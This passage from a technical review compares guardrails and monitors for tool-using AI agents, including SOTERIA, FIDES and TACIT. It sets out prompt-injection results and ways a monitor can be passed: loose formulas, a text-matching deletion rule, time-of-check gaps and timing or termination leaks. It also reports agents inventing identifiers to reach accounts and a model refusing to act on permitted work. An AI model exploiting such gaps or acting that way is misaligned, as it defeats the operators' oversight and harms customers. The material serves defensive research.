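Both are exceptions to the proof, so an attacker would like to trigger them. *Robust declassification* requires that untrusted data not influence what the agent releases. Costa and colleagues get a form of it by requiring every consequential call to have trusted inputs, and not also checking secrecy. If a user asks her agent to send a test result to her specialist, the request is trusted and the agent sends it, but if a web page prompted the call, FIDES blocks it as untrusted.

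When FIDES makes an exception for an untrusted Boolean, it in effect endorses one bit, and a policy can declassify a secret Boolean in the same way. These bits add up, as they do in the loop over diagnoses, so a designer who allows such exceptions should also limit how many a single run can use.

SPA doesn't have endorsement yet. Girrens and Wang suggest adding a limited form of it that raises trust only after an explicit check. They also suggest a separate label for each field of a record and, as in FIDES, a separate trust requirement for each argument of a tool.

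### What timing and stopping still reveal

The guarantees that Russo and Sabelfeld discuss are *termination-insensitive*, which means that they ignore what an observer learns from a program stopping or getting stuck. This plan passes the Denning rule, but it reveals a customer's four-digit PIN:

```
for i in range(10000):
    send_message(supplier, i)
    if i == pin:
        loop_forever()
```

No call breaks the rule, because the secret branch sends nothing and the running label drops before the next message. But the supplier can still learn the PIN, because it is the last number they receive.

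These attacks are slow because the plan has to try the possible values one by one. Russo and Sabelfeld cite a result that an attacker can't learn the whole secret this way in time polynomial in its size. Finding a random 128-bit key could take up to 2¹²⁸ messages, but finding a four-digit PIN takes at most 10,000, so the result offers little protection for short secrets.

Banning endless loops rules out this program, but a plan can still leak a secret by stopping when something fails. SPA ends a request if a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. If a step fails inside a branch that depends on a secret, the plan never sends a message that was due after the branch, and the missing message reveals which arm ran. Tallam and Miller recommend having tools return errors as ordinary results, so that a plan can continue in the same way after success or failure.

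A monitor can itself create this leak by stopping a run, as happened in the clinic's program with fixed labels. When an analyser rejects a plan before the run, its verdict can't depend on a secret that no tool has fetched yet.

Timing can reveal which branch ran even when every run finishes. If one branch asks a quarantined model a question and the other doesn't, the next public message goes out later on the first branch. Tallam and Miller put the typical delay for GPT-4, now an old model, at one to two seconds, which a recipient could notice without special equipment. They suggest padding sensitive operations to their longest possible duration and denying untrusted code a precise clock. Padding a language model's answer would slow the program considerably, because the longest possible duration may be far above the usual one.

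Designers mostly leave these channels out of their guarantees. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network packets, and Li and colleagues exclude whatever an isolated app might learn about the host computer by indirect means. Tallam and Miller also warn about a loop that fetches a web page a secret number of times, so that the site's access log reveals the number. The Denning rule is enough here because the loop's length depends on a secret, so the label covers every fetch.

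## What do the guarantees rest on, and what must still be checked during the run?

A proof about a plan holds only if its assumptions are true. He et al. list three for SOTERIA: every tool behaves as its contract states, every answer from a language model inside the plan meets the condition attached to it, and the plan has no loops. SOTERIA can ensure the third before the run by rejecting plans that loop. The other two depend on what happens during the run. If a language model's answer fails its condition, SOTERIA asks again a limited number of times and halts if those answers fail too.

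The guarantee also depends on assumptions that aren't on the list. The formulas must express what the airline meant, and a flight that was on the ground when the agent checked must still be on the ground when the agent cancels.

### The policy may be wrong

If a gate and a whole-program analysis use the same formal rules, a wrong rule can cause errors in both. Dantas and colleagues use the term "false assurance" for cases where the checker reports no violation in an unsafe plan. To show how common mistranslation is, they cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

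*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024) tested whether language models could describe simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), so that a conventional planning program could solve them. The researchers' software turned each answer and the correct version into graphs of objects and facts, filled in any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the two graphs matched. GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent without any training for the task, and Dantas and colleagues give the best fine-tuned model's score as 34.2 percent.

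Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and 94.4 percent described a puzzle with a solution. But for roughly seven in ten answers, a planning program would have found a valid plan for the wrong puzzle.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would translate an airline's rules, because GPT-4o is old and the start and goal of a puzzle are not a policy. The gap between valid and correct is the more lasting problem, because software can't compare a formula with what the airline meant. Even for puzzles, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could use the exact comparison for only three kinds and compared structure instead for three others.

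SOTERIA therefore has people check the rules. A language model drafted the formulas and contracts, and He and colleagues then went through each policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data had at least one formula if a trace could express it. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the retailer and 41 for Toolathlon. When they audited their experimental results, they still found that some formulas were wrong and others were missing, and they corrected the set.

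Some of the published formulas are still looser than the rules they represent. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but neither connects the amount to the reason. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without violating either formula.

A second gap involves several calls. He and colleagues describe an agent without guardrails that upgraded a reservation to business class because business tickets qualify for cancellation, which they call a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the cancellation would satisfy both published formulas on cancelling if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

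SOTERIA's run-time monitor can't catch either fault, because it uses the same formulas as the proof. Catching them requires evidence from another source, such as the old conversations that NOMOS replayed, or an employee who reads a sample of real traces. A separate cap inside the compensation tool would at least limit the cost of a mistake.

### The tool contracts may be false

Whole-program analysis relies on tool contracts more than a per-call gate does, because it runs before any tool has returned a result. SOTERIA's monitor therefore checks each result against the contract during the run and aborts on a mismatch. The abort can't undo the faulty call, but it stops the agent from acting on the result.

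The test covers only what the contract states about a tool's inputs and outputs. If the contract for `no_flights_flown` requires only that the tool return true or false, a wrong "true" satisfies it, and SOTERIA continues.

Sometimes there is no result to test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes four ways in which a call can go wrong:

- **Timeout after dispatch:** the server starts or even completes the action, but its reply doesn't reach the agent.
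- **Delayed visibility:** the action succeeds, but a lookup soon afterwards returns the old data.
- **Partial success:** only some of a compound action's effects take place.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because another process has changed the data since the agent read it.

A timeout can defeat the $500 limit on refunds. Suppose the airline's server pays a $300 refund but the reply gets lost. SOTERIA reports the error to the model, which can try again. SOTERIA adds a call to the trace only after the tool returns a result, so the trace doesn't show the first refund. The second attempt therefore passes the limit check, and the customer receives $600 in total.

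The agent could look for the first refund before it tries again, but the refund might not be visible yet. Payment systems commonly use an *idempotency key* instead, a unique code that stays the same on every attempt. The server recognises the code and doesn't pay twice.

### Data may lack labels, and commands may escape the checks

A label analysis protects only data that somebody has labelled. TACIT, which uses the Scala compiler to check an agent's code, puts a protective wrapper around any file from a folder marked as classified. If an employee pastes an API key into a project's public notes, the agent's code receives the key as ordinary text, and the compiler does not reject code for printing it. The only protection left is the model's tendency to avoid leaking secrets, which varied widely between models in the tests without wrappers.

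A stricter default would treat all unlabelled data as secret and untrusted, but it would block many harmless actions until somebody added the labels. *Cordon* (2026) describes a comparable default for tools. Cordon intercepts each call before it has any effect. If a tool provides no description of the resources it uses or the effects it will have, Cordon either rejects the call or records a violation without preventing the damage.

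The compiler's checks don't cover what external commands do either, so TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues suggest keeping the list to specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. A sandbox is sensible even with a short list, because `sbt`, which builds Scala projects, runs code from the project's own build files. An agent that may edit those files can therefore make `sbt` do far more than build the project. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the command can reach, whatever code it runs.

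SOTERIA's rules for terminal commands have the same weakness because they match text. One rule blocks any command that contains both the letters `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, and a protected file extension such as `.csv`. A script that deletes the file another way may pass, and the rule would block a harmless command such as `format report.csv` because "format" contains "rm".

### The flight may leave after the check

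Suppose an airline's plan checks the flown status, asks the customer to confirm, and then cancels.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:50 | The verifier approves the plan |
| 13:57 | `no_flights_flown("RES123")` returns true |
| 13:58 | The agent asks the customer to confirm |
| 14:00 | Her flight departs |
| 14:02 | She says yes, and `cancel_reservation("RES123")` runs |

The proof is still correct, because the trace contains an earlier check on the same reservation that returned true. A gate with the same rule would also allow the cancellation, since the rule doesn't limit how old the check can be.

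The delay between 13:50 and 13:57 does no harm. The verifier used contracts and no live data, so it could have approved the plan a week earlier. The trouble comes from the five minutes between the check and the cancellation. (Replanning can stretch that interval, if the proof of a new plan relies on a lookup from an earlier stage.)

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of it in agents built on language models. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 AgentDojo tasks needing at least two tool calls contain a step that relies on something the agent read earlier, which could have changed since. This shows that opportunities for this fault are common, but not how often anything goes wrong.

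The defences had mixed results. Rewording the user's request reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which relied on GPT-4o to judge which pairs of tools were risky, caught 14 percent of the faults in the agent's own plans. Joining two risky calls into one tool worked better and cut the average gap in Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of runs with a fault fell from 12 to 8 percent.

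The fault can also occur inside a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines browser agents, where the page can change after the agent picks a button but before it clicks. The subject has had little attention so far, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review from July, puts only two papers in this category.

The airline could start by adding a time limit to its rule:

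c.time − c′.time ≤ 60 seconds

Here c is the cancellation and c′ is the flown-status check. A gate can enforce this limit by refusing a cancellation that comes too late and having the agent check again. The corrected SOTERIA plan checks the flown status, then works out the booking's age, then cancels. Swapping the first two steps would bring the check closer to the cancellation. Both changes shorten the time between the check and the cancellation, but a flight can still leave during that time.

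To close the gap, the database has to test the condition as part of the change:

```
UPDATE reservations
SET    status = 'cancelled'
WHERE  id = 'RES123'
  AND  status = 'confirmed'
  AND  departed = false
```

If the record shows that the flight has left, this command changes nothing and the tool can report a refusal.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared putting the condition inside the write with other methods on a PostgreSQL database. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment while an agent's proposed action was waiting. When the software checked the condition first and wrote afterwards, 45.5 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same as with no check. With the condition inside the write, none of 3,520 decisions did. The researchers forced a change during every wait, so the 45.5 percent figure reflects their mix of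 scenarios, not the risk in ordinary use.

A database can instead refuse the write if anything has changed since the agent read the record. That is also safe, but it stops many harmless actions. Applied to the airline, the three tests would behave like this:

| Change before the cancellation | Has anything in the system changed? | Has this reservation changed? | Does the condition still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
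| The record shows that the flight has departed | Block | Block | Block |
| The customer picks a vegetarian meal | Block | Block | Allow |
| The system logs an unrelated message | Block | Allow | Allow |

In the experiments, the test in the second column blocked all the harmless changes, and the one in the third column blocked 80 percent. The condition inside the write blocked none and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds.

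The test in the third column usually compares version numbers, and its reliability depends on where the number comes from. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number that the language model put in its proposal, unsafe writes got through in 4.9 percent of decisions because some models copied the number wrongly. When the software recorded the number itself, no unsafe writes got through.

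A condition inside the write catches only the hazards that somebody thought of. The researchers added five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and all five got through. A condition on one record also can't test facts kept elsewhere. If departures are recorded in another system, the airline has to coordinate the two systems, and even then the check will miss a departure that nobody has recorded yet.

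### The model may not follow the plan

In its default mode, SOTERIA has a language model carry out the finished plan. The model receives the plan as a *worklist*, a flowchart that gets shorter as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the cancellation branch disappears and only the refusal remains. But the model can still call any tool, so a proof about the plan doesn't guarantee what happens during the run.

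The SpecMonitor covers this difference by checking every call against the trace, whether or not the call is in the plan. Before the run, it sorts the formulas by the tools they mention, so a cancellation triggers a check of only the formulas it could break. It needs no solver, because it can look through the actual calls and compare their values. When the task ends, it also checks whether any call the policy requires is missing.

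When a call is blocked, the model gets the reason and the current worklist. It can look for another branch that leads to the end of the task, and needs to improvise only if there is none. An ordinary gate can report what was wrong with a call, but it can't provide an alternative route worked out in advance.

If the verifier can prove only part of a plan, SOTERIA adds a warning to the model's instructions for each unproved rule. The model may ignore these warnings, so the guarantee for those rules comes from the monitor.

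For high-stakes work, SOTERIA has a strict mode that allows only the calls available at the current point in the plan. In He and colleagues' example, a customer wants to cancel RES123 and also look up RES456. If the model tries the lookup when the plan has reached the cancellation, the default mode allows it because reading a record breaks no rule, but strict mode blocks it because the plan has no lookup at that point.

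Strict mode runs only fully verified plans and skips the SpecMonitor's check of the trace. That seems reasonable for a task with one plan. In a long conversation, it could miss violations that span several plans, because each plan's proof starts with empty call logs and, according to the published description, nothing in strict mode would add up the refunds from different plans.

ACE, CaMeL and TACIT avoid the problem by having ordinary software run the program. TACIT runs the code that the compiler accepted, and no model chooses the next step within it. The guarantee then depends on the software. Odersky and colleagues list the compiler, the library of tools and the system that runs the code among the parts a user has to trust.

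An interpreter can't change the program during the run, so the program has to allow for failures. TACIT turns an error into an ordinary value, which later code can test or keep secret like any other. But if the customer unexpectedly asks about RES456, the model has to write another program.

### Inserting a test where the proof fails

When a proof fails because one fact is missing, the agent's builder doesn't always need a new plan. A tool can rewrite the plan so that it tests for the fact during the run. Suppose the refund tool requires a positive amount, but the contract for the reservation lookup says nothing about the price. The verifier would have to prove

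Σ(s) ⇒ price > 0

and it can't, because Σ(s), the formula for everything known at that point, allows a negative price. A rewriting tool could put a test around the call:

```
if resv.price > 0:
    refund(rid, resv.price)
else:
    stop("The reservation has no valid price.")
```

The verifier now has to prove

Σ(s) ∧ price > 0 ⇒ price > 0

which is true whatever Σ(s) says. The rewritten plan passes, and it behaves exactly as before whenever the price is positive.

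As with the refund limit, the test should come before the plan cancels anything. Here the tool can put it right after the lookup, which supplies the price. But if the refund amount came from the cancellation's result, the test could only run after the cancellation, which would be too late.

Inserting a test cannot fix every fault. If a plan never calls `no_flights_flown`, a test has no value to examine, so somebody has to add the call, which can use resources and have effects of its own. SOTERIA sends such plans back to the planner. The closest it comes to inserting a test is checking a condition on a language model's answer during the run.

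Inserted tests are most useful where a proof covers nearly everything and a few facts about the data are missing.

### A permitted plan may not be what the user wanted

Suppose the customer has two reservations, RES123 and RES132, and asks the agent to cancel the first, but the planner mixes up the digits. Both bookings are less than a day old and she has flown no part of either trip, so the rules allow her to cancel either one. The agent therefore cancels the wrong reservation even though the verifier proves that the plan obeys every rule, the gate allows every call, and every condition holds when checked against the database.

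He and colleagues therefore define success by two separate conditions, that the trace obeys the policy and that the customer's task is done. With GPT-5.4-mini on the retail tasks, SOTERIA recorded no violations but completed only 35.1 percent of the tasks.

It is safer for the agent to ask the customer before it cancels a reservation than to rely on a rule that it may cancel only the one she named. To apply that rule, somebody would have to extract the reservation number from her message, and could make the same mistake. The agent's question should give the destination and dates as well as the number, because she is more likely to notice the wrong city than two swapped digits.

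## Which method has done better in experiments?

Most of the tests described so far compared one system with an unprotected agent or with a version of itself. He and colleagues also ran rival guardrails on the same tasks, with the same models and tools. They used 207 tasks: 50 from the airline, 114 from the retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, chosen because they involve terminals, files or documents. Every agent received the policy in plain English and had one attempt per task. There were five set-ups:

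- an agent with no guardrail
- NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call
- AgentSpec, with SOTERIA's formulas translated into its rule format
- Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), another rule-based monitor, which checks preconditions and conditions that must hold throughout a run
- SOTERIA, with both its verified plans and its run-time monitor

The benchmarks' own software decided whether an agent had completed a task. He and colleagues counted the task as a success only if the run also broke none of their formulas. The table shows the share of successes, with the best of the other four set-ups beside SOTERIA:

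| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, SOTERIA | Retail, best other | Retail, SOTERIA | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

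SOTERIA had no violations in any of these runs. The other set-ups avoided violations in at most 93 percent of tasks in any run. A high percentage can mislead, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. AgentSpec reached 93 percent with GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, but the agent completed only one of the 43 tasks and broke a rule in doing so.

The rival guardrails often didn't help. In eight of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent had at least as many successes with no guardrail as with any of the three rivals.

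### Why Opus 4.6 improved so much

The largest gain was at the retailer, where Opus 4.6 went from 46.5 to 90.4 percent. Without a guardrail, it often collected everything it needed and then failed to act. In one task, it identified the customer, the order and the replacement product in 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. It called the expected tool in only 57 percent of the tasks that required a change to the database. A plan that specifies the next call fixes this failure to act, which has little to do with breaking rules.

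The size of the gain is less certain, because the agent without guardrails did surprisingly badly. It completed 53.5 percent of the retail tasks even when violations didn't count against it. When Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on the same benchmark, two open models completed about 75 percent with ordinary tool calls. The set-ups differ, since He and colleagues ran their models at a low reasoning setting and had the same model play the customer. Still, the plan might have helped a stronger baseline less.

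On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2 percent) without guardrails and 8 (18.6 percent) with SOTERIA. But the model broke a rule in 8 of those original 13, so the number of tasks it completed without breaking a rule rose from 5 to 8 with SOTERIA. Many Toolathlon rules concern working habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, so a user who only wanted the finished files might reasonably prefer the agent without guardrails.

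As with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA cost more in the customer service tests and less on Toolathlon. These are the average charges per task for Opus 4.6, followed by the same spending divided by the number of successes:

| | No guardrail, per task | SOTERIA, per task | No guardrail, per success | SOTERIA, per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.32 | $0.80 | $0.61 | $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.37 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.71 |
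| Toolathlon | $0.97 | $0.43 | $8.36 | $2.32 |

SOTERIA cost less per successful task on two of the three benchmarks. These figures exclude the hours people spent writing and checking the formulas.

### Where the zero violations came from

SOTERIA combines a plan, a proof and a monitor, so its overall score doesn't reveal which of them did the work. He and colleagues therefore added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below comes from their main experiment:

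| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | GPT-5.4-mini, successes | Gemini 3 Flash, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, no guardrail | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan with verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verification and sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| All of these and the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification on its own removed three violations with each model. That effect is small for a method that proves properties of every path, and it is within the variation between repeated runs. It was small because the model carrying out the plan did not have to follow it. With sub-plans, nearly all plans passed verification in the test described earlier, but a dozen violations remained here, so most of them probably came from the model departing from its plan.

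The monitor removed all the remaining violations. Agent-C's gate also brought airline agents to full compliance with its own rules without using a plan, so a plan isn't necessary for that result. The plan mainly helped agents finish their tasks. Without the monitor, planning with verification and sub-plans raised successes by 16 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Gemini. Adding the monitor raised them by another 10 and 24 points, respectively, mostly on tasks that agents had already been completing but with a rule violation.

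The ablation doesn't include the most useful comparison, the same monitor without a plan. AgentSpec comes closest because it used translations of the same formulas, but it still allowed violations, so it differs from SOTERIA in enforcement as well as planning. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA averaged 50.8 percent successes and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA had only three planning retries in those runs instead of eight, which may explain why it fell short of its earlier 60 percent. The evidence that verified plans beat a rule-based monitor is therefore weak for this model. The gaps for Opus 4.6 are too large to be due to chance, but nobody has repeated the ablation with that model.

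The perfect compliance score calls for the same caution as Agent-C's, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforced. They also don't say whether they reran the agents after correcting those formulas during their audit. The completion rates are more independent, because the benchmarks' own software produced them.

### When the gate is a language model

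Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *The Verifier Tax*, which tested whether blocking unsafe calls leads agents to finish tasks safely. They ran 2,970 episodes on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark used in the SOTERIA tests. The agents used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

The researchers compared an ordinary agent with two that had a verifier. In both of these, a single model planned the next step, proposed a call, and then judged the proposal. One verifier had general instructions, and the other also had the policy's rules. The plan covered only the next step, so the experiment tested per-call gates, not whole-program analysis.

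With GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier caught 94.1 percent of forbidden proposals. Yet the share of tasks that any agent completed without a violation was below 5 percent in almost every setting, and never above 5.3 percent:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Completed safely, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
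| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues conclude that the models could not find a lawful alternative after a block. They report that between nearly zero and 21 percent of blocked episodes still succeeded, although their detailed results for policy rejections range from 6 to 26 percent. These figures are weaker evidence about blocking than they seem, because the models did poorly at the tasks whether or not they were blocked. Among all the episodes with a verifier, 21.3 percent of those without a rejection or a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7 percent of those with rejections but no tool errors.

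The verifier also had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a customer, which left a gap for made-up identifiers. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved such identifiers. In one case without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got access to an account. The verifier would probably have approved this search. Sah and colleagues suggest a fixed rule instead, which would reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. SOTERIA and NOMOS already use rules of this type.

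If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the system let the third through anyway. A strict gate would never do this, so the study doesn't measure what strict gates achieve. This exception made little difference to the results, since it applied in only 28 episodes, and when the researchers recounted those as failures, the number of successes fell by one. The larger difference from a strict gate is that a language model made the decisions.

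The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as agents without one, because the planner and the verifier both need extra model calls, and each call processes the growing conversation again. A gate made of ordinary code avoids these extra calls. In the SOTERIA tests, the median step took about one second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because blocking a bad call early saved the agent from a longer recovery.

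A newer comparison, this time for coding agents, also favours fixed rules over a judge. *Tether* (2026) describes a rule-based gate that watches the requests a program makes to its operating system. On runs within the gate's scope, it caught all 199 harmful ones and raised false alarms on 5 of 218 harmless ones. Claude Code's Auto Mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, caught 173 and raised 77 false alarms. A version of the judge that took the policy into account raised only 32 false alarms but caught only 164 harmful runs. Leaving out runs beyond the gate's scope favours the gate. The gate also handles text searches poorly. A search opens every file in a folder, so the gate treats the agent as having read any secret file there and blocks what it does next.

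### Planning first or going step by step

None of these experiments isolates the effect of writing a plan before acting. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of agent on the same tasks. One worked step by step, one wrote a plan but didn't have to follow it, one followed an unchecked plan, and one followed a plan that a verifier had approved. The verifier, a language model, checked that the tools existed, the arguments fitted them, and each step had the data it needed.

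The researchers measured how often agents completed a task and how often every call in a run was *executable*, meaning that the tool could carry it out in the current state. A cancellation with a missing reservation number would fail this test, but one that broke the airline's policy might pass. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ToolSandbox:

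| Agent | BFCL, all calls executable | BFCL, completed | ToolSandbox, all calls executable | ToolSandbox, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Optional plan | 78% | 78% | 82% | 61% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% |

Following an unchecked plan helped agents finish tasks but made them issue more calls that failed. With Llama-4 Maverick, an older open model, 138 of the 148 BFCL tasks completed this way included a failed call. Checking the plan removed most of the failed calls. Such calls are harmless if the agent can try again, but they matter more when a call can take partial effect or use up a customer's only attempt.

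The benefit didn't carry over to customer service. On 164 airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.4 completed the most (51 percent) with an unchecked plan, while the step-by-step agent had the highest share of runs without a failed call (95 percent). In a separate test that started from the same plans, adding a GPT-5.4 verifier raised the share of runs without a failed call by 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

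Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated as the customer says new things, though they didn't test this explanation. SOTERIA writes a new plan after each message, which may be one reason it did better on similar tasks. Its verifier also checks whether plans follow the policy, not just whether each call can run.

Planning first shows a clearer advantage in experiments with attacks. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built Baya, an agent that writes a complete Python program before it visits a website. Baya writes the program from a prepared description of what the site can do and tests it on made-up responses. If the program fails on the real site, Baya may revise it up to three times, but it receives only restricted error messages, such as a note that a search filter doesn't exist. The model that writes the program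 never receives text written by other users of the site.

On 581 web tasks, Baya completed 77.8 percent, and a step-by-step agent with the same information about the sites completed 66.7 percent. In tests with 84 attack cases, prompt injections succeeded against the step-by-step agent 16.2 percent of the time and never against Baya. Baya was slower, taking an average of 327 seconds per task, while the other agent took 87.

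Neither agent had a gate or a formal policy, so, as with ACE, the security result supports committing to a program early but not proving properties of that program. The result also covers only attacks that add new actions. A seller's planted text might still lead Baya to buy the wrong product, which Chow and colleagues do not aim to prevent. Some of the gain in completed tasks may come from Baya's testing and retries.

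The benchmark also suits planning first. An earlier analysis of the collection the tasks come from found that an ordinary program could do 81 percent of them and that the rest needed a language model only to interpret text. None required new steps based on what the agent found. A benchmark full of tasks like the to-do list described earlier would probably have favoured the step-by-step agent. Both agents also benefited from descriptions of each website that people had to write by hand.

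### Do the results hold for stronger models?

Stronger models than any of these are now in use, and the findings don't all apply to them equally well. A monitor with a fixed rule blocks a forbidden call whichever model proposes it, but how often it has to do so varies by model. Without guardrails, Opus 4.6 had 11 violations on the airline tasks, against 29 for GPT-5.4-mini. The difference was smaller in retail (17 against 25) and on Toolathlon (34 against 42), so the better model still needed enforcement.

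It's harder to predict how much plans will help. In tests by Rezaeian and colleagues, the advantage of a checked plan over working step by step shrank as the models improved. On ToolSandbox it was 23 points for Llama-4 Maverick, 13 for GPT-4.1 and 4 for GPT-5.4, and on BFCL it fell from 52 to 33 points. In SOTERIA's tests, by contrast, the strongest model had the largest retail gain. Both results could be right, because a strong model needs less help choosing the next call but also writes better plans. SOTERIA's gain also partly reflects how reluctant Opus 4.6 was to act without a plan.

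The safe completion rates in *The Verifier Tax* probably carry over least to much larger models. The models it tested had 9 and 20 billion parameters and failed most tasks even without a verifier, and Sah and colleagues say that much larger models may recover from blocks differently. The overhead is more likely to persist, because a stronger model still has to make all the calls needed to plan, act and judge at every step.
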